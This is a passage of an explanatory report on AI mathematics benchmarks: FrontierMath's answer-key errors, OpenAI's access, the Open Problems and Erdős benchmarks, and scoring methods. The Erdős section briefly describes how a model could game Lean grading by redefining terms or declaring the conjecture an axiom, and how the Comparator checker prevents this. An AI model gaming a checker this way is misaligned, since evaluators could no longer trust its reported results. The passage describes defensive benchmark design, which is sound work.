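In 2024, Epoch AI asked reviewers to recheck a random sample of problems, and about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rate of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and treated 10% as a cautious estimate of the overall error rate.

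Two more mistakes in Tier 4 surfaced in January 2026. One was in the grading program, which had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI had kept the answers, so it could regrade them. The other was in the wording of a problem, so Epoch AI had to rerun the stronger models on the corrected version.

量子位 reports that OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its own models. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search every problem for possible errors, and mathematicians checked the models' findings. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

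The final count was higher still. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems and dropped five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and dropped seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems were corrected or dropped, or 42%. Digital Applied writes that Epoch AI called this rate comparable to ImageNet's, but Epoch AI made that comparison in 2024, about the earlier error rate of 1 in 20.

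An unlucky sample cannot explain the low estimate from 2024. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing fewer than two errors. Unless the problems that Epoch AI added later were far worse, the reviewers must have missed most of the errors. One plausible reason is that they followed the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, which makes it easy to repeat the author's mistake.

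### One model before and after the repair

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 before the repair and 72.5% after it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the later score, from Epoch AI's testing, at about 75%. Epoch AI used the same instructions and token limit for both versions of Tier 4, but the number of private problems fell from 48 to 41.

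The 35.4% is 17 of 48 problems, and the 72.5% is about 30 of 41. Just removing seven faulty problems would raise the score to 17 of 41, or 41%. If GPT-5.5 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%.

So the repair can explain nearly the whole increase, but only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. That seems unlikely given its score on the 29 problems that needed no repair, of which it had solved only 17 (assuming it had earned no credit on faulty ones). But GPT-5.5 had helped to find the errors, so a problem was especially likely to be corrected if GPT-5.5 had the right answer and the answer key did not. Ordinary variation between runs may account for the rest of the increase.

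### The false ceiling

Suppose that a share *e* of the problems in a test have wrong answers in the key, and that a model correctly solves a share *p* of all problems. If it never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, its score will be

score = *p* × (1 − *e*),

and the ceiling is 1 − *e*.

Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty, or about 43%. That puts the ceiling on scores near 57%, not the 95% implied by the 5% error rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. A model that could solve 87% of the problems would then score about 50% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version and Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one, so the two models may have been much closer in ability than their scores suggest. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect of the faults, because a model can sometimes earn credit on a faulty problem, for instance by working out what the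 author meant.

Wrong answers in the answer key also make models look more alike. If one model can solve 60% of the problems and another 90%, a maximum score of 57% reduces their scores to 34% and 51%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. The better model still comes first, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the repair raised scores but left the rankings similar.

Epoch AI reached this ceiling in October 2025 without recognising it. It found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once, and guessed that unlimited further runs would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models available at the time.

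If the errors were spread evenly, only about 166 of those 290 problems were sound. That almost exactly matches the 165 problems solved, which is probably partly a coincidence, but faulty answer keys must have caused many of the failures.

Epoch AI had also picked ten unsolved problems at random and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. The model solved none of them. Many of these problems presumably had wrong answers in the key, and more attempts would not have helped with those, so the result was weaker evidence than it seemed that the problems were too hard for GPT-5.

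Errors in an answer key also affect forecasts. Epoch AI had projected that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. With the old answer key, scores would probably have stayed below 60%, and readers might have concluded that progress in mathematics had stalled.

### Why finding the errors took strong models

When a model's answer differs from the key, either one could be wrong. If the key has wrong answers for 42 of 100 problems, a model that can solve only 2% of the problems will disagree with the key on about 99 of them. Checking all 99 would uncover the 42 errors, but the model would be no help, because a mathematician could just as easily check all 100.

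A model that can solve 90% of the problems gives answers that match the key on about 52 of the 58 sound ones and differ on the other six and the 42 faulty ones. Of these 48 mismatches, 42, or 88%, point to a real error. Each mismatch is therefore worth a specialist's time, and the model can supply a worked solution to check.

This kind of audit was therefore impossible in November 2024, when the best models scored under 2%. Specialists could have solved every problem from scratch, but each problem would have taken hours or days.

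Answers that are hard to guess also help auditors find errors in the answer key. If two models independently arrive at the same large number and the key contains a different one, the key is probably wrong. Mathematicians still need to make the final decision, because both models could have misread an ambiguous question in the same way. By September 2026, models had matched the stored answer to every problem in Tier 4. This gives some assurance about the repaired version, since such a result would be very unlikely if many of those answers were still wrong.

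### What a correct number leaves untested

A grading program gives a correct number one point, however the model found it. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. He said that AI systems used to find numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding relevant papers is a useful research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

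Knowledge of the literature generally seems to matter. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to the need to adapt obscure results in some problems. In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch AI describes the test as one of deep background knowledge and precise calculation.

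Mathematicians usually want a proof, which First Proof requires and FrontierMath doesn't. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system on First Proof in June 2026 got six or seven of ten research problems basically right. This is lower than the 88% Fable 5 scored on Tier 4 that month, but Fable 5 was not included in that First Proof test, and ten problems are too few to measure how much harder it is to write a proof.

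The test also barely measures mathematical taste, because the author has already chosen a question worth asking, knows that it has an answer and tells the model what type of object to return. Researchers often have to work without this help. GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum on Tier 4 but solved only 3% of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected for *FrontierMath Erdős*, and even there the model didn't choose the questions.

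All of this makes it hard to infer a model's ability from its score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* asks what to conclude if the next model raised the score from about 30% to 60%. Someone who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether the model has begun to reason like a researcher or has only solved more of the problems that need little originality.

The main argument for numerical answers is that a program can grade them with almost no human work. Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 produced 9,280 answers. If each were a proof that took an expert half an hour to read, grading them would take 4,640 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A program also applies the same standard to every model, and it can regrade old answers after a correction, as Epoch AI did in January 2026. Numerical answers are therefore a sensible choice for comparing many models over time, provided that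 a smaller test with proofs checks whether the reasoning is sound.

### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI later paid for Tier 4 as well.

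The public learned of this late because Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder without permission. It received permission only after the November 2024 announcement, shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 results. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work or who would see it. Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told them the sponsor was an AI company, and promised to inform future contributors from the start.

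OpenAI can see all 290 of the original private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it can see 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. Digital Applied reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch AI's main safeguard is to withhold the rest and compare scores on the shared and withheld parts.

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. In Tier 4 it scored lower on the problems OpenAI had, 25% compared with 55% on the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of which were among the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

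GPT-5.4 Pro's 52% is also below the ceiling of about 57%, which a model that had memorised the faulty answer key could have passed.

This evidence makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but it could easily miss a modest advantage. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI withholds only solutions, so OpenAI could still use the problems to decide what its models should practise. Other developers cannot do this. Epoch AI is the sole owner of its next project, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

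## Using unsolved problems as the top rung

Now that models have solved every problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4, evaluators who want a harder test can use problems that nobody has solved. Models cannot have memorised the solutions, because none exist yet, and each problem solved adds to mathematics. But these problems have no answer key, and experts cannot read thousands of attempted proofs.

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems contains only problems whose solutions a program can test, such as a polynomial, a graph or an algorithm. A second Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, also includes problems that call for a general proof, which the model must write in Lean so that a computer can check it.

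### Testing the object instead of the argument

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can take longer than anyone could wait, but multiplying the factors to check them takes a moment. Every problem in Open Problems has this property and comes with its own program for checking solutions, called the verifier.

For the M23 problem, the verifier tests whether a candidate polynomial has the symmetries of M23. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test every number. For these, Besiroglu and colleagues explain, the model must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing this check is strong evidence of a general solution, but it isn't a proof.

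Epoch AI tests its verifiers on already-solved variants of the problems. When it launched the pilot in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve these variants, so they could follow the instructions. They showed little promise on the unsolved problems, and sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

A verifier can check a proposed object but cannot show that none exists. If none does, or if the smallest one is too big to check, every model will fail the problem, however good it is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. So a model might solve every solvable problem and still leave a third of the list unsolved, and nobody would know that the benchmark was saturated.

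### Four tiers of importance

The tiers in Open Problems measure how much mathematicians would care about a solution. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews problems that others propose. When a problem could fit more than one tier, Epoch AI picks the lower one, because downgrading a problem after someone has solved it would be disappointing.

| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
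|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is no priority for a large research programme. | Graphs that prove a lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be pleased if their typical work reached this level. Few people outside the subfield would engage with it. | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
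| Major advance | The median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note, and would probably make time to understand at least the outline. | The M23 polynomial |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know. It would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. | An algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing can untie a knot |

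Epoch AI retires a problem once someone has solved it, because the solution is published and later models could look it up. A model released in December therefore faces different problems from one released in March, so Epoch AI reports no percentages. The benchmark supports conclusions such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet made a major advance", but it is not useful for ranking models.

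### Proofs that a computer checks

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Lean makes many of these problems gradable. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows. This line is a complete proof that the square of an even number is even:

`theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) := h.mul_right n`

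The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof is short because Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contains the fact that an even number times any other number is even. A grader only has to understand the statement. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds, however long or strange the proof is.

The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős come from the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Bloom catalogues them on a website, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. Some of the problems are central to whole fields, while others were forgotten and turned out to need only a small change to a known method. For the benchmark, Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting to him, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

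A model can solve a task by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A model could cheat by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by declaring the conjecture to be an axiom. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and all the definitions behind it to match Epoch AI's own copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

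The Lean statement may still not capture the original problem. Fifty of the statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

### Why formalizing can dwarf the proof

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. At 50 lines to a page, that would be 24,000 pages. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that mathematicians already accept. Mathlib did not contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to include a full derivation of it from first principles.

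A low score on the Erdős benchmark can therefore mean that a model found no argument, or that it found one and ran out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI avoided Lean in Open Problems partly for this reason. It also wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean, and worried that Lean might contain obscure bugs that models could exploit.

| | Open Problems | Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 problems (July 2026) | 68 conjectures (August 2026) |
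| The model submits | An object or an algorithm | A Lean proof or disproof |
| Checker | A separate program for each problem | Comparator for all of them |
| Attempts per model | Four | One |
| Limit per attempt | 1 million output tokens | $300 and 72 hours |
| Literature | Web search | Offline collection of papers up to 2022 |
| Result | A list of solved problems | A percentage |

### The first Erdős run

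Epoch AI first tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Only Astra solved any problems, and its score of 3% is a rough estimate because it is based on just two successes.

Astra proved problem 126, which concerns prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247, and disproved problem 74, which concerns graph colouring, in 15 hours for $218. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and colouring it means giving joined points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if two colours were enough for any finite part of it after deleting very few lines. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number of deletions allowed grows slowly enough with the size of the part. This result covers all such graphs, so a verifier that inspects a single object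 could not have confirmed it.

Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if all subsets of those numbers must have different sums. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ work, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not fall below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that no such limit exists.

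This success doesn't count towards the score because it cost $405, which was over the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. It later recalculated the costs and discarded the solution. If Astra had been as cheap as Sol, its score would have been three out of 68. A budget in dollars shows buyers what they can get for their money, but a price cut can then raise a model's score without any change in its ability.

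Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

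Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. In total, this cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again, so these figures exaggerate how quickly the returns fall. Still, Astra missed problems in a single attempt that it could solve with more, and it didn't solve most of the list even with several attempts.

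The conjectures also overlap a little. Mathematicians know that the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour is five, six or seven, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one of them would settle all three and could raise a model's score by more than four points, which is more than Astra's total score.

### OpenAI's October proofs

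On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in them, of which OpenAI considers 63% fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The best-known result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November.

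OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Almost all of the results, though not the zeta result, came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes little work compared with reading the proofs. The Lean statement of the zeta result, for example, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

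The release led at once to solutions of many of the Erdős conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom record on the benchmark's page that models and people had together solved 17 of the 68 (25%) by 29 October. This figure is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because solvers could use unlimited attempts, undisclosed budgets and any amount of human help.

The published proofs will also make the test harder to use. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none could have learned the solutions. For later models, evaluators can exclude every problem solved before the model's cutoff. But removing all 17 solved problems would leave 51 conjectures, on which Astra's benchmark score is zero. Evaluators would also have to recalculate old scores on the remaining problems before comparing them with new ones.

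### What eight months of upkeep involved

Epoch AI's change log for Open Problems shows how much work a list of unsolved problems needs. The first problem that Epoch AI credited a model with solving was about hypergraphs, which generalise graphs by letting a line join more than two points. The mathematician Will Brian had proposed the problem and placed it in the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's own tests, three other models also solved it at least some of the time.

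On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed this problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. In March it had removed another problem, also after an AI system solved it, because no solution would have been publishable on its own.

Both decisions may be right, but judging a problem's importance after it has been solved is risky, because solved problems look easier. Besiroglu and colleagues had presented the benchmark as a way to register in advance which problems are interesting. If maintainers re-examine mainly the problems that AI solves, the list of AI successes will make AI look weaker than it is. They can reduce this bias by reviewing solved and unsolved problems together, and by keeping removed problems on record with their original tier.

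Epoch AI removed two more problems in July because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. One was the knot problem, which had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough. If the log is complete, the benchmark had 16 problems at the end of February, and Epoch AI had removed four of them as unsuitable by the end of July. In September, Epoch AI removed another problem because it was no longer confident that the required object could be small enough to check.

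Faulty verifiers are harder to notice than wrong answers in a key. In FrontierMath's earlier tiers, many errors came to light when strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. On an unsolved problem, a verifier that rejects every correct solution gives the same results as a sound verifier would if the problem were too hard for the models. Maintainers therefore have to test each verifier in advance on solved variants of the problem, preferably with several different kinds of solution.

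### Credit when people and models work together

Epoch AI originally credited AI only with solutions that a model had found completely on its own, and credited people with the rest. Two cases in August 2026 tested this rule. A team had found the M23 polynomial with AI assistance, and one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a solution found by a team of three people and Claude. That solution was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places.

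On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and updated several problems. Epoch suggests counting such solutions as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A problem can therefore be reclassified from a human solution to an AI solution without any new mathematics, so plots of AI solutions over time should use one rule for the whole period.

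Epoch AI relies heavily on authors' accounts of who did what, and authors follow different conventions for crediting AI. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans, whereas Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The same division of labour could therefore appear as human work in one paper and as AI work in another. Official runs of the Erdős benchmark avoid this problem because the model works alone in a published set-up.

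### Whether the Poincaré disproof solves a listed problem

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched smoothly with it. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which no smooth match exists.

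Open Problems includes this conjecture in its highest tier, but the task covers only one way to disprove it. Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* asks for two knots that are related in a particular way. The first must form the edge of a smooth disc in a four-dimensional ball, and the second must not. Such a pair would disprove the conjecture. The model has to write out every step that links the two knots, and the verifier runs a standard knot program on the second.

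OpenAI's model used a different approach. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that the model's lead paper distinguishes the exotic spheres using surfaces made of parallel tori (doughnut shapes). The Lean proof uses yet another argument, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a public build accepted it with no missing steps and only the standard axioms. Neither argument, as described, provides the two knots.

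So the disproof settles the conjecture but doesn't solve the listed problem. We still don't know whether a suitable pair of knots exists, and Epoch AI had warned from the start that this method might not yield a counterexample. Finding a pair would now only disprove the conjecture a second time, which hardly fits the definition of a breakthrough, so Epoch AI has good reason to retire the problem or lower its tier. A benchmark built like FrontierMath Erdős would have avoided this difficulty, because the theorem that OpenAI's model proved in Lean is the negation of the conjecture, and Comparator accepts a correct proof whatever method it uses.

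### Are checkable problems a fair sample?

Because Open Problems relies on verifiers, it is restricted to questions with a concrete answer, which are most common in combinatorics and number theory. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format, while a proof would not. The hypothesis was proved three and a half months after Epoch AI expanded the benchmark, so Open Problems could not have registered the most famous mathematical result of the year.

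Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and says AI may be especially good at finding concrete objects, in which case success on the benchmark would exaggerate what models can do elsewhere. Romik expected AI's breakthroughs in the coming year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. OpenAI's October release is evidence against this, since only 78 of its 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. But OpenAI chose which problems to try, so the release isn't a random sample of mathematics either.

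Lean widens the range of problems a benchmark can include, but the selection is still biased. Bloom's selection reflects his own interests as well as Erdős's. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern one topic, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Neither benchmark tests the ability to build a theory or find the right question to ask. Litt finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

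Human referees catch some of what the programs miss. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade proofs of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for a total of $36, and a system built on it answered nine for $1,888. But only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, a weakness that neither a verifier nor Lean would detect.

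### Announced successes and unreported failures

AI companies choose which of their results to announce, and the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, objects that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". According to the announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. Readers can't learn from ten selected successes how often the model failed or what the failures cost.

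Fixing the list of problems in advance answers this objection. When Epoch AI reports two successes out of 68 at $300 each, readers also learn about the 66 failures. OpenAI has also become more open, disclosing in October that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. That puts its success rate at about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. But it published the prompts for just ten of the results, and outsiders cannot tell how it picked the 4,000.

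Open Problems provides less information about failed attempts than the Erdős benchmark does. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the verifiers, and the terms require buyers to report successes but not failures. Epoch AI also stopped displaying models' failed attempts on its website in June 2026. Readers can still see which problems remain open, but not how hard anyone has tried to solve them.

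### The Fields medallists' objection

A benchmark could be fair and fully reported and still do harm. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued that AI companies damage mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the Leiden Declaration, makes the same point in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding".

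The objection is especially strong for Lean, because a model scores as soon as the kernel accepts its proof, even if no person can follow the idea behind it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet fully understood Astra's five proofs, and that the impact of such results will depend on experts understanding them. They also give an example of how that understanding can start from a machine's proof. While trying to follow the disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this version more natural.

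Romik defends such tests by arguing that a solution is useful to mathematicians in itself, unlike the answer to an invented exam question. When a model solves a problem, Epoch AI notifies the people who proposed it so they can help explain the solution. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results.

These replies are reasonable for five proofs but weaker for 722 papers released in one day. Models can now produce proofs much faster than specialists can absorb them, and neither benchmark's scoring rewards clear explanations. Bloom advises looking beyond the scores and asking whether the methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how mathematicians understand a field. The answers may take years or decades to emerge, he warns, but new frontier models now come out every few months.

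## Keeping basic tests useful

Basic tests such as GSM8K are too easy to separate frontier models, which get nearly every question right. Developers still use these tests on small models and on large ones partway through training. They can also show whether a model has become worse at something, how reliable it is, and how it compares with models from years ago.

### What easy questions still measure

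During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them to see whether the training is working. An early checkpoint would score zero on contest problems but may already do better than chance at finishing sentences. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a model that improved steadily over 50 checkpoints and calculated which HellaSwag questions would reveal most about its ability at each one. Those questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end.

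Their method therefore chooses each question to suit the model's estimated ability so far. They tried it on six models and six benchmarks. With 50 questions per benchmark, scores fluctuated about a third as much between checkpoints as with a fixed set of 50 that an earlier method selected.

Easy questions also reveal regressions that hard ones can miss. Kordi and colleagues found that a small model did worse on easy puzzles after they trained it on hard ones.

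Old tests also connect today's scores to earlier ones. A small new model that scored 80% on GSM8K and 20% on the mock AIME would link the two tests much better than GPT-4 does, but only if someone still tested it on GSM8K.

### Scoring finer than right or wrong

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can compute this probability for each option and count the most probable option as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct.

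The evaluator can also record the probability of the correct answer itself, called the answer probability. A related score is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(answer probability) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

Lower scores are better, and halving the probability a model gives the answer adds one bit to the total. Dividing the total by the answer's length in bytes (one for each letter or space in plain English text) keeps long answers from looking worse just because they contain more text. It also allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

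Suppose the question is which room has a shower, and the options are bathroom, bedroom, kitchen and garage. Throughout training, the model gives "bedroom" a probability of 1/8 and "kitchen" and "garage" 1/32 each. The rest goes to "bathroom", which has eight letters, and to text that isn't among the options.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "bathroom" | Bits per byte | Share among the four options | Model's choice |
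|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/256 | 1.00 | 2% | Bedroom (wrong) |
| 2 | 1/64 | 0.75 | 8% | Bedroom (wrong) |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.50 | 25% | Bedroom (wrong) |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 57% | Bathroom (right) |

The probability of the correct answer quadruples from each checkpoint to the next, but accuracy stays at zero through the third checkpoint and then jumps to 100% at the fourth. On a real test, the model starts answering different questions correctly at different times, so overall accuracy rises more gradually.

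Answer probability also has a weakness, since it doesn't include the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the probability of "bedroom" had risen to 3/8 by the fourth checkpoint, the model would still choose it, yet the bits per byte would be the same 0.25. The correct answer's share of the probability among the four options would be only 36%, which would reveal the problem.

Evaluators need access to a model's probabilities to compute any of these scores, and many companies don't provide that access. The scores also work better for models that answer immediately than for models that reason at length first, because the probability they assign to an answer may change completely as they reason.

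### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, researchers began to describe some abilities of language models as emergent. On certain tests, small models scored no better than chance, and scores rose only in models trained with a large amount of computing power. This suggested that new abilities could appear without warning.

Critics replied that the sudden rise could come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce an answer of ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token the score is 3%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. So steady improvement on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump.

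Later work has largely confirmed that finer scores reveal progress that accuracy misses. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They preferred scores that rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently across checkpoints. When they varied only the type of score, answer probability was the better score in 93% of its comparisons, and accuracy in 6% of its own.

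Accuracy was more useful for three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, than for the smaller ones, though it still won only 37% of comparisons, against 63% for answer probability. Three models are weak evidence about the effect of size, but the result fits the shower example, where accuracy starts to show progress only when the correct answer is about to overtake the others.

Some sudden rises may also reflect a narrow skill that a model really lacks at first. A multiple-choice test can list the options as A to D and have the model name a letter, or it can leave out the list and measure the probability the model gives each answer as a continuation of the question. Qian and colleagues found that leaving out the list worked much better for the small models, which had not yet learned to match an answer to its letter. A model can therefore give "bathroom" the highest probability when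 asked where showers are found, yet choose the wrong letter when the options are listed.

None of this lets anyone predict exactly when accuracy will rise sharply, because that also depends on how probable the wrong answers are. A threshold in the score can also matter in practice, since a program with nine correct lines and one wrong one may be useless even if its author is close to getting it right.

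### Choosing basic tests for training decisions

Developers often have to choose between collections of training text. Training a large model on each would cost too much, so they train small models and assume that the best collection for a small model will also be best for a large one. A test helps with this choice only if it ranks the collections in the same order for small models as for large ones.

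*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each test, how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two large models would score higher. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which trains open models, used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on one of 25 text collections.

A test's signal can be defined as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a single model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. On the school science questions of ARC Challenge, for example, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. If models trained on two different text collections score one point apart on that test, their order may depend on when the developer stopped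 training.

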